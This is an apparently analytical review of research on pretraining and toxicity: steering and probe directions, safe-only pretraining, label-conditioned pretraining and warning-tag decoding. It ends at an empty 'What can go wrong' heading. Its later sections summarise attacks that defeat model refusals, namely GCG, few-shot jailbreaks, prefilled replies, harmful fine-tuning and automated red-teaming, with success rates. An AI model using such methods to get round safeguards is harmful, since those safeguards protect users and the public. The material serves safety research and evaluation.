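Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two items appeared together in the training data. It rose above 90% once the items had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. If a relation is too rare, the model may have no such formula for it even if it knows the facts. For example, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model answered 84% of questions about them correctly, but causality was 44%.

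These thresholds held throughout training, from 41 billion tokens processed to 2 trillion. The same number of examples is about 50 times smaller as a share of the data at the later point, so the number seems to matter more than the share. If this were also true of toxicity, adding toxic text would help less as corpora grow.

The clean model in the 4chan experiment may already have seen plenty of toxic text, roughly 100 million tokens if about 0.5% of its 20.1 billion training tokens were toxic. But unlike a single fact, toxicity includes thousands of insults, slurs and insinuations, many of them rare, and a model may need to see each kind often enough. Merullo and colleagues' evidence is correlational and covers only factual relations, so it supports the general idea that frequency produces usable directions but doesn't give a threshold for toxicity.

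### Is toxicity a single direction?

Several models, including GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 and BERT, have a usable toxicity direction without deliberately added forum text. Wang and colleagues found that their method of removing toxic directions from BERT worked on Wikipedia discussions, news-site comments and RealToxicityPrompts. Extra toxic text can therefore only sharpen these models' existing representation of toxicity.

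However, one direction doesn't capture all of the toxicity, as Yang and colleagues showed by testing three directions in GPT-2. This matters for the entanglement measure, which gives each feature a single direction. If threats, slurs and contempt have partly separate directions, one could become easier to isolate while another stays mixed up with harmless concepts.

### Is a separable concept also less entangled?

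Li and colleagues conclude that their 4chan models represent toxicity with less entanglement, but they never measured entanglement in those models. An exact measurement is impossible because, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out, it would require knowing the true features that a model has learned. Researchers could make a partial measurement by finding directions for a few dozen concepts that steering might disturb, such as anger, slang, religion and mentions of ethnic groups, and computing their overlap with the toxicity direction in all six mixtures.

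Probe accuracy is a poor substitute, because a concept can be easy to detect and still overlap heavily with another. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this in artificial data where they knew the true directions. They measured separability as a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the average activations of two groups divided by the variation within them:

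SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the difference between the two averages, and each trace (Tr) adds up one group's variance over all dimensions. In the artificial data, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well μ matched the feature's true direction, and −0.01 with the largest overlap between any two features. That overlap is a property of the whole set of features, whereas Li and colleagues' measure concerns one feature at a time, so the result doesn't rule out a link between separability and the entanglement of toxicity. It does suggest that extra toxic text might also help by making the direction that researchers estimate from labelled examples more accurate, even if the features themselves overlap as much as before.

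### Detecting toxicity and controlling it

Separability seems to predict how well steering works in real models. Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of 0.76 between their ratio and the effect of steering, across six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They steered it towards 36 behaviours by shifting its activations by the difference between the average activations for answers that matched the behaviour and answers that didn't. Behaviours with better-separated activations responded more strongly and reliably. Even so, steering moved about a third of test questions in the wrong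 direction, and the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis building on this work, attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single direction can't describe well. Both studies scored multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how steering affects the quality of freely written text.

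These correlations support Li and colleagues' view that a clearer concept is easier to steer. But the best direction for detecting a concept usually isn't the best for changing it. Suppose toxic and non-toxic texts differ by 1 on average in each of two activations, and that among texts of the same kind, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. A good probe divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the activations weights of 1 and 1/9. A push along the probe's direction therefore barely changes the second activation. If later layers use both activations to choose words, half of the difference they use remains almost unchanged.

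Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes the variation within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, and a large one gives the plain difference between the averages. They compared steering effects at the same amount of change to the model's predictions on neutral text, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best closer to the difference between the averages than probing did. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They didn't test toxicity, but their result means that a one-point gain in probe accuracy can't be converted into an expected gain from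 steering.

Steering sometimes fails altogether where a probe succeeds. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, separates information that is present in the activations from information that lines up with the model's output. To test for the second, he applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, to activations from earlier layers. In the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, a small trained network recovered the right answer on more than 70% of prompts for each of five tasks. The model's final step recovered none, and steering there had no effect. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the success of this output test correlated closely with the success of steering (0.86 to 0.91).

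*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical exam questions. The probe was more than 80% accurate, but each of three versions of steering with it lowered the model's exam score by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Toxicity is probably easier to steer than medical accuracy, since it shows up directly in word choice. Li and colleagues' comparison of toxic tokens is their weakest evidence, but by Billa's account it is more relevant to steering than their probe accuracies, because it tests whether the toxicity direction lines up with the output.

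ITI also uses probe accuracy to choose where to steer, which isn't always a good guide either. In the speech models tested in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), steering tended to work better in layers with more accurate probes in one setup (a correlation of 0.64), but the correlation was zero in another.

### A harder push

ITI scales its shift by the spread of activations, which may explain part of the advantage more simply. If 4chan text widens that spread, the same steering strength shifts activations further in the 10% model than in the clean one, and the 10% model's toxicity would fall more even if toxicity were no easier to isolate.

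The losses fit this explanation. At strengths of 4, 8 and 12, steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28, a ratio of roughly 1 to 4 to 9, as expected if the rise in loss grows with the square of the push. The 10% model's loss rose by 0.03, 0.23 and 0.61. If equal pushes raise the loss equally in the two models, the 10% model received a push about 1.4 times as large at strength 8 (√(0.23/0.12)) and 1.5 times as large at strength 12. At strength 4, the rises are too small to compare after rounding.

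By this estimate, medium steering pushed the 10% model about as hard as strong steering pushed the clean one. At those settings, the two models had nearly the same RealToxicityPrompts scores, so a harder push could account for the 10% model's lower score at equal steering strength. The 10% model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen, so a harder push explains only part of the difference there. It also can't explain why the 10% model did better with prompting and DPO, neither of which uses the spread.

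The same losses are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' own explanation. They expected aggressive steering to damage a model trained on filtered text more, because its toxicity direction would overlap more with other concepts. But at equal strength, the 10% model was damaged more. Their explanation can still be right if that model was pushed harder, so the wider spread may be a missing part of their explanation as well as an alternative to it.

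Separating the two explanations would take little extra work and no new pretraining. Researchers could steer Li and colleagues' 12 models again with shifts of the same absolute size and report the spread in each of the 30 steered heads. If the 10% model then lost less general ability for the same drop in toxicity, the cause would be a cleaner direction. If its advantage on ToxiGen disappeared, the original result would mostly reflect how ITI sets the size of its shifts.

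## Are models that saw only safe text harder to make refuse harmful requests?

Research on safe-only pretraining mostly measures how often models comply with harmful requests, not how toxic their wording is. In the most direct comparison, a model pretrained only on safe text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text, a gap small enough that it may be due to chance. Adding text that explains or rejects harm made a much larger difference.

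Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took both measurements in *Safety Pretraining*, using requests from four public collections and an automatic judge. An answer counts as compliance if it clearly does what was requested. Vague or very short answers don't count, nor does text that only discusses the harmful behaviour. The judge's instructions don't mention rude wording, so a lower compliance rate is not evidence of lower toxicity.

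### Sorting and rewriting the web

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using the design of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The training text included FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, as well as programming questions and mathematics. They scored web text for safety from 0 to 5, and the score determined what happened to it:

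| Score | Examples of what earns it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or mention of illegal acts | Keep unchanged |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual mentions of stressful topics | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, brief mentions of political or religious beliefs, medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewrite |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Rewrite |
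| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal acts | Turn into refusals and moral education |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turn into refusals and moral education |

A toxicity filter would keep much of this text. A sober news report that mentions a stabbing contains no rude words but could score 3 on this scale. Safe-only pretraining keeps only text with a score of 0, so it also excludes much ordinary writing about politics, religion, crime and war.

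To score the text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web pages and used those ratings to train a small classifier. The classifier's training set combined 30,000 web pages with 9,000 toxic examples, drawn equally from 4chan, ToxiGen and a public set of toxic comments. The researchers then scored the corpus with both this classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model and took the higher score, which catches more unsafe text but also marks more harmless pages as unsafe.

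A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did the rewriting and produced about 100 billion tokens. It turned each text into a podcast script, a textbook chapter, a talk between a parent and child, or one of several other formats, mostly for children aged about 11 to 14. The instructions were to keep the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even if quoted alone. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynchings were and connects them to racism. Earlier instructions produced text that left out key details, and asking for a teacher's script worked better.

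For text scored 4 or 5, a model wrote a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request based on the original and the other politely declines, explains why, and may suggest an alternative. The researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations to add variety. To make the moral-education text, the Llama model rewrote these dialogues as articles about the ethical principle involved, in the style of an educational website.

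### What each kind of text changed

Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on each mixture and gave every model the same instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the examples taught refusal. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The capability column shows average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge.

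| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe-only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe-only, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The mathematics training matters because the models looked alike after safety training alone. Maini and colleagues describe both the unfiltered model and the model with every addition as complying with almost no harmful requests at that point. They also write that mathematics training nearly quadrupled the unfiltered model's compliance rate, which would put its starting rate closer to 10%. Whichever starting rate is right, harmless further training undid much of what the unfiltered model had learned about refusing.

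The ablation therefore tests how well refusal lasts, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is to teach. Every model received the same safety training, so the results don't show how much each one needed. A safe-only model might need more refusal examples, or it might learn to refuse equally well from the same number and then lose the behavior faster.

The 5-point gap between the safe-only and unfiltered models is the weakest result in the table. Maini and colleagues give one figure for each mixture, with no error bars or repeated training runs. If the test used 500 requests, the choice of requests alone would give the difference a standard error of about 3 points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is far too large for an error of this size to explain.

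Moral education lowered the rate the least of the three additions, although Maini and colleagues present it as having the largest gain. Rewritten text lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by a further 8.5, and moral education by a further 5.1. The additions came in a fixed order, and moral education came last, when there was the least room to improve, so the table can't rank them fairly. A fair ranking would need a separate model for each type of text added to the safe-only corpus.

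A model can pass a refusal test by refusing everything. To check for this, the researchers sent their models 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, and the safety-pretrained models were at least as helpful as the standard ones.

### Why might safe-only text weaken refusal?

Maini and colleagues explain this by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns hasn't learned how to respond to them. This resembles the argument from the 4chan experiment, but here the model learned more about harm, at least for this purpose, from calm explanations of it than from the original wording. Adding the original unsafe text to the safe-only corpus, which gives the unfiltered model, lowered the rate by 5 points, while adding rewritten versions of the milder unsafe text lowered it by 10.

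That result weakens the case for raw harmful text. If a model needs to know what harm is to refuse reliably, a developer can teach it without leaving threats and slurs in the corpus. The result doesn't settle whether rewritten text would help with toxicity in the same way, because a parent's explanation of a racist postcard, for example, contains little abusive wording from which a model could learn the direction that steering uses.

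The unfiltered text was also much cleaner than its name suggests, because most of the web text had passed a test of educational value. The ablation therefore compares safe-only text with mostly respectable pages that mention sensitive subjects, and it provides little evidence about the effect of training on 2 billion tokens of /pol/.

Another possible explanation is that the safe-only corpus is narrower, with fewer topics and probably less fiction, argument and reporting. During instruction tuning, the model then sees kinds of harmful requests it has rarely seen before, and it may learn to refuse those particular phrasings without connecting them to anything else it knows. The capability scores show little sign of this narrowing, since the safe-only model averaged 42.7% and the unfiltered one 42.8%. But as in the 4chan experiment, some of these tests had almost no room to show a loss. On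 MMLU, for example, both models scored about 27%, close to guessing. None of the nine tests focuses on the subjects the filter removed.

### Starting the additions later

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Dylan Sam and several of the same researchers, varied when a model first saw the additional text. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, using safe-only text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% and the enriched mixture for the rest, so the 0% model had the additions throughout and the 100% model never had them.

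| Switch after | Safe-only tokens (billions) | Tokens after the switch (billions) | Average on seven capability tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 | 480 | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 | 240 | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 600 | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, gives the clearest sign that safe-only text loses facts. The model that had the additions throughout answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the safe-only model, and this test accounts for most of the difference between their averages. In the earlier ablation, though, the safe-only model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 35.2%. The researchers probably ran the test differently in the two studies, since the scores are so far apart. In the timing study, they asked the questions without giving worked examples.

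Sam and colleagues measured compliance in the base models, after instruction tuning, and after an epoch of GSM8K training. They also compared two ways of generating text. In ordinary sampling, the program picks each token at random from the model's ten likeliest candidates, in proportion to their probabilities. Safe Beam Search instead keeps several candidate continuations and drops those after which the model is most likely to produce a warning tag it learned in pretraining. The best time to switch depended on both the test and the method:

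| Test | Safest switch, ordinary sampling | Safest switch, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Under the GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four. After instruction tuning, the models that switched partway through also did better than the one that never switched. These results agree with the earlier ablation's finding that safe text alone is a poor basis for refusal, but the two projects share researchers, methods and data, so they aren't independent.

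Under Safe Beam Search, an early switch worked best on ordinary requests, but a later switch worked best against GCG, the attack that the 4chan experiment also used. A developer who expects users to attack the model would therefore choose a later switch than one who mainly wants safe answers to ordinary requests.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model benefits from learning general language first because it can then connect what it learns about safety to concepts it already has. For Safe Beam Search, they hypothesize that long exposure to the warning tags makes the tag probabilities more reliable. The study's design allows other explanations. The 20% and 60% models were trained on all of the additional text in the later part of training, so that text may have had a stronger effect because it was more recent.

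### What the timing study can't separate

A model that switched earlier also saw more rewritten text and more refusals. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because the results didn't improve steadily with the amount of this text. Their argument works only if the differences between the models are real. A better design would give every model the same number of additional tokens and vary only when the model sees them.

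The shaded bands in the charts cover five seeds, but these may not be five separate pretraining runs. One caption refers to five training runs, while the description of the methods mentions five samples of each model's answers and five fits of each probe. Each pretraining run took 32 H100 GPUs for six or seven days, roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, so five repeats of every version seem unlikely. If the bands reflect only sampling and probe fitting, small differences between the 0%, 20% and 60% models could be due to chance variation between pretraining runs.

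The study also has no model pretrained on unfiltered text. It can show that safe-only text does worse than safe text followed by explanations and refusals, but not that it does worse than unfiltered text. The evidence for the second claim is still the 5-point gap in the earlier ablation.

### Separating safe from unsafe text

Sam and colleagues also tested how clearly each model's activations distinguish safe from unsafe web text. They trained linear probes on the final layer's activations at the last token of 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random unsafe text a higher score than a random safe one.

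The earlier the model switched to the enriched mixture, the more accurate its probes were. The improvement was slight when the pretraining text had no warning tags. It was larger with tags, and the 0% model did best in that case. The first and middle layers showed the same pattern at lower accuracy.

This fits Li and colleagues' explanation of the 4chan results, that exposure sharpens a concept. Rewritten text and refusals alone also produced some sharpening, but the larger gain required the tags, and the tagged passages were the original harmful ones. "Unsafe" here also covers crime, violence and dangerous advice, so better separation of unsafe text doesn't establish that the models separated toxic wording any better.

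Separability also did not predict refusal under ordinary sampling. The 0% model separated safe from unsafe text most clearly, but the models that switched at 20% or 60% were safer in most tests. The 0% model did best only when Safe Beam Search used that separation through the warning tag. A model's internal distinction between safe and unsafe text may have little effect on refusal unless the decoding method or the training connects the two.

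### Did later tests agree?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retested two instruction-tuned models released by the Safety Pretraining project, a baseline and one pretrained on filtered data. They attacked each model in several ways and graded its answers to 250 harmful requests for willingness and correctness.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one when the researchers fine-tuned it on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. It was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt shows several harmful requests with compliant answers before making the real request. The two models had similar general abilities, so a difference in competence is unlikely to explain this. Perhaps a model that knows less about harm is more likely to simply continue the pattern in the examples. O'Brien and colleagues suspect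 that filtering can remove precise technical knowledge but not a general tendency to comply. They caution that results from 1.7-billion-parameter models may not hold for large ones.

These results partly support the original finding. The few-shot result is consistent with the safe-only model's higher compliance, while the fine-tuning result is slightly in the opposite direction. The fine-tuning was much harsher than training on mathematics problems, because its data directly taught the behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent.

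In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the 4chan experiment, asked whether a model trained on safe text can still give unsafe answers. They built an artificial world of drugs and health effects in which they controlled every fact a model saw. The model is allowed to say that drug B causes heart failure, because a patient might need to know about side effects. It must refuse to name a drug that causes heart failure, because that question comes from someone who wants to hurt a person. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world.

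Removing every passage that went from a harmful effect back to a drug didn't prevent harmful answers, because the models could work them out from the facts that remained. Attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time when the attacker wrote the first word of the model's reply, and the rate was 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

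Rewriting did worse than removal in this world, with success rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, the reverse of what Maini and colleagues found on web text. This is probably because the harm in the artificial world is a piece of knowledge. A passage that names the drug and warns that using it this way is dangerous still teaches which drug to use. On the web, many harmful requests need little special knowledge, and a model mainly has to recognise them as harmful. Rewriting can teach a model to do that but leaves the facts in place, so its value depends on whether the danger lies in the facts or in the model's willingness to help.

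Li, Tang and colleagues also attacked SafeLM, the released model with Maini and colleagues' additions. Both SafeLM and an ordinary baseline refused nearly all direct requests, but after fine-tuning on harmful examples, both complied more than 75% of the time. Safe Beam Search lowered SafeLM's compliance rate, but the rate stayed above 60%. SafeLM and the baseline differ in both pretraining and safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of SafeLM's recipe failed. But we can tell that the recipe's protection against harmless fine-tuning doesn't extend to deliberate attacks on the weights.

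Their own method adds a short safety verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words, in both pretraining and instruction tuning. It kept compliance with harmful requests near zero after harmless fine-tuning and at 7% after harmful fine-tuning. To get these results, the developer had to mix a few safety examples into the user's data and change the prompt format so that the model began with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rates rose to 20.8% and 79.5%. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it without either measure.

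One result from this project suggests that the benefit of starting safety training in pretraining may shrink as models grow. The main 1.7-billion-parameter model detected 91% of unsafe responses when it was trained to give verdicts from pretraining onward, and 80% when that training took place only in post-training. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those trained to give verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size, though they never quite caught up. Larger models seem to learn more from a limited set of safety examples, so a gap between safe-only and unfiltered pretraining at 1.7 billion parameters could be smaller, or gone, in models as large as those companies sell.

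## Can labelling toxic text replace removing it?

Labelling toxic text can often replace removing it, provided that every prompt starts with a label meaning "non-toxic". Models pretrained on labelled toxic text write far less abuse than models pretrained on a moderately filtered corpus when the prompt has this label, but they are slightly more toxic when it doesn't. Researchers call this approach conditional pretraining. The main studies of it for toxicity date from 2023, and most used models that were small even for that time.

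### How a label changes what a model writes

A classifier first scores the training text, and a program attaches a label to each piece according to its score. The model then trains on the labelled text in the usual way. To generate, the developer puts the good label first and lets the model continue. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled each sentence separately. For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ and labels c₁ to cₙ, their training maximises

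log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

which is the ordinary objective applied to a slightly longer text. The model learns what kind of sentence follows each label, and also which label is likely to come next.

The label helps because an ordinary model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Its probability for the next word w is a weighted average:

p(w | context) = p(w | context, good) · p(good | context) + p(w | context, bad) · p(bad | context)

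Suppose the context is a heated argument, and the model gives a 30% chance that the next sentence is abusive. If a certain insult has a probability of 0.1 in abusive sentences and 0.001 in others, the ordinary model gives it a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.031. With the good label in front of the text, the probability should be 0.001, about 30 times lower.

Bayes's rule shows why this needs toxic text:

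p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

If a corpus contains no toxic text, every sentence is good, so p(good | x) and p(good) both equal 1 and conditioning on the label doesn't change the probability of any sentence. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment in general as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence.

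In the ideal case, labelling and filtering would give the same output, because p(x | good) is the distribution of the text that survives a filter. Real models differ from this ideal in ways that probably favour labelling. Filtering out toxic documents also removes the facts and topics they contain. With sentence labels, the model also trains on polite sentences that come straight after abuse, most of which a document filter would remove. These examples match the situation the model faces when a user types something abusive.

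### One insult under six treatments

Suppose an angry thread about parking, about 2,000 tokens long, includes the comment "The car park fills up by nine. Only an idiot would leave a car on the grass." The first sentence scores close to 0 for toxicity, the second scores 0.8, and the whole thread scores 0.6.

| Scheme | What the model trains on | What happens at generation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.5 | A polite text in place of the thread | Nothing special |
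| Good and bad tokens | A "good" token before the first sentence, a "bad" token before the second | The text starts with the "good" token |
| MEDA | The thread, usually with "toxicity: 0.5" at the top | "toxicity: 0.1" goes before the prompt |
| INST | The thread, usually with "This is a toxic post. Post:" at the top | "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" goes before the prompt |
| Harmfulness tags | The thread with about 100 warning tags scattered through it | The decoder avoids text that makes a tag likely |
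| Safety verdicts | A verdict after each passage, and an end marker after an unsafe one | The model writes its own verdicts and stops after an unsafe one |

The last two schemes come from research on harmful requests. Their classifiers look for harm, and they might well let this comment pass.

If the rest of the thread were polite and its overall score were 0.3, MEDA, INST and the filter would all leave the insult in the data, unlabelled. Only a label on the sentence itself would mark it as toxic.

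### Good and bad tokens

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and labelled it with a "good" token if the score was at or below a threshold and a "bad" token if it was above. After trying several values, they set the threshold at 0.00056, which is so low that many harmless sentences probably received the "bad" token. They left 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

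They compared this with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. One filtered out documents with a high average score and repeated the rest to keep the number of tokens equal. Another, unlikelihood training, trained the model normally on good sentences but taught it to make the words of bad sentences less likely. The other two gave more weight to sentences with better scores.

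The researchers then had each model write 4,096 texts without a prompt. The average toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model with good and bad tokens, about 13 times lower. Detoxify had supplied the labels as well as the final scores, so some of this drop is built in. To measure general ability, they took texts written by GPT-3, then one of the most capable models available, and computed

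(1/N) Σᵢ log [p_GPT-3(xᵢ) / p_model(xᵢ)]

which is lower for a model whose predictions are closer to GPT-3's. For toxicity, the labelled model did best both on this measure and on the toxicity score.

Filtering came second on toxicity, and how it compared in general ability depended on the test. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, the labelled model 71.4 and the filtered model 71.0, with error margins of 0.5 to 0.7. On predicting the last word of a passage, the labelled model slightly beat the ordinary one, while the filtered model did worse. Filtering had large drawbacks in the study's other two tasks, avoiding leaks of personal information and writing tidy Python code. Labelling therefore looks better than filtering overall, but the differences were smaller for toxicity alone.

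Korbak and colleagues also measured toxicity under attack, which the 4chan experiment's test with harmful requests didn't. A version of InstructGPT wrote prompts meant to draw offensive replies and built on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The best prompts drew an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the labelled model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. But unlikelihood training badly damaged that model's ability to predict the last words of passages. Scores for every method were still rising after ten rounds, so a longer attack would have drawn more toxic replies.

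### Labels from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues next asked whether a developer could add the labels after ordinary pretraining. They took models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and fine-tuned them with feedback for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. None matched the model trained with labels throughout. On personal information, that model scored 0.0013, while the two fine-tuned models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023 (lower is better). The gap on toxicity was also large, and the fine-tuned models were easier to provoke into producing toxic text.

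The comparison favours fine-tuning in one way, because developers normally spend far less than 10% of their training tokens on it. But it also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because adding two new tokens to a finished model's vocabulary made the model worse for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The 1.66-billion-token run had more time to recover and still fell short, so this early decline can't explain the whole gap.

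Labels may not need to cover the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 (2023) got good results on toxicity with control tokens added to only a fraction of its pretraining data.

### Written labels against a topped-up filter

Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA labelled whole samples of 2,000 tokens instead of sentences. Their first method, MEDA, added "toxicity: 0.5" to samples with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more and "toxicity: 0.1" to samples below 0.1, though it is often described as adding the raw score. Their second method, INST, wrote the label as a sentence chosen at random from a few versions, such as "Complete the following text in a respectable manner." They didn't label samples that scored between the two thresholds. They also left about 10% of the toxic samples unlabelled to help the model generalise. MEDA left about 79% of the corpus unchanged and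 INST about 65%.

They compared both methods with a filter that replaced every sample scoring 0.5 or more, 4.14% of the corpus, with clean samples. This is a stronger baseline than most filtering studies use, because the filtered model trains on just as much text. The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts for models trained on 150 million samples, or about 300 billion tokens.

| Training text | Label at generation | 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
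|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 37% | 35% |
| Filtered and topped up | None | 31% | 28% |
| MEDA | None | 34% | – |
| INST | None | 34% | 30% |
| MEDA | Non-toxic | 16% | – |
| INST | Non-toxic | 14% | 11% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from prompting with the label at generation. An INST model prompted without the label is somewhat more toxic than the filtered model at both sizes. With the label, it is less than half as toxic.

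Prabhumoye and colleagues never put "This is a non-toxic post" in front of the unfiltered or filtered models' prompts, so part of the 14% could reflect how an ordinary model responds to such a sentence. In the 4chan experiment, a polite instruction alone considerably reduced the toxicity of a model that had seen 4chan text. That effect probably explains little here, because MEDA's bare "toxicity: 0.1" worked nearly as well, and it means much less to a model that hasn't learned it.

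Labelling more of the data reduced toxicity further. In the 357-million-parameter model, labelling 11%, 50% and 90% of the cleanest samples reduced toxicity probability at generation by 27%, 48% and 60%. Finer labels worked less well: exact scores such as 0.01 or 0.67 reduced it by only 7%, against 36% for MEDA's two values in the same comparison. This may be because exact scores split the examples among dozens of labels, so each label appears less often in training.

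A stricter filter closes some of the gap between filtering and labelling. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.35, and again replacing the removed text with clean text, reduced the smallest model's toxicity probability by 37% rather than 18.5%. INST with its label reduced it by 59%.

Labelling had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 54.4% for the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model and 53.7% with INST, and at 8.3 billion parameters INST was slightly ahead. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that all three methods improved the detection of biased language, and that filtering improved it most. The small models' results are weak evidence, because their detection scores (AUC) were between 48 and 57, where 50 is guessing. At 8.3 billion parameters the scores were 54.7 for the ordinary model, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST. In the one model large enough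 to do the task, filtering didn't harm detection when the corpus was topped up afterwards. This conflicts with Longpre and colleagues' result for filters that shrank the corpus.

### Warning tags and Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues used harmfulness tags to reduce compliance with harmful requests, not to reduce rude language. They inserted a special warning token at random positions in each passage that their classifiers rated unsafe, and never in safe text. The number of inserted tokens was 5% of the passage's length, which led to a lower attack success rate than 3% or 10%.

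Because of this design, the probability that the model gives to the tag works as a built-in harm detector. If the tag makes up about 5% of the tokens in unsafe text and never appears elsewhere, then

p(tag | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far)

A tag probability of 1% therefore means that the model gives the passage about a 20% chance of being unsafe. Nobody has to supply a label at generation, but the program that picks the words has to read the tag's probability. Safe Beam Search does so while it keeps several candidate texts, called beams, in play at once. With two beams and four possible next tokens for each, one step goes as follows:

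1. Extend each beam with its four likeliest next tokens, which gives eight candidates.
2. For each candidate, compute the probability that the next token would be the warning tag.
3. Discard the four candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Of the remaining four, keep the two that the model finds most likely as text.

The second step adds a lot of computation, because the model has to process eight candidates per token where ordinary beam search would process two. The search also compares candidates only with each other, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and keeps the less harmful half even when all are harmful.

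After further training on school mathematics, the model with tags in its pretraining text complied with about 8% of harmful requests. A model with ordinary pretraining, trained on the tags only from instruction tuning onwards, complied with about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that tags have to be part of pretraining. But the gap probably overstates the effect of timing, because the second model's pretraining was standard in other ways too. Rewritten text, refusals and moral education brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tags. If the first model was also trained on these, the tags and the decoder account for roughly 12 of the 22 points. Adding tags during instruction tuning still helped somewhat, since the unfiltered model without them complied with 38.8% of requests.

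### What can go wrong

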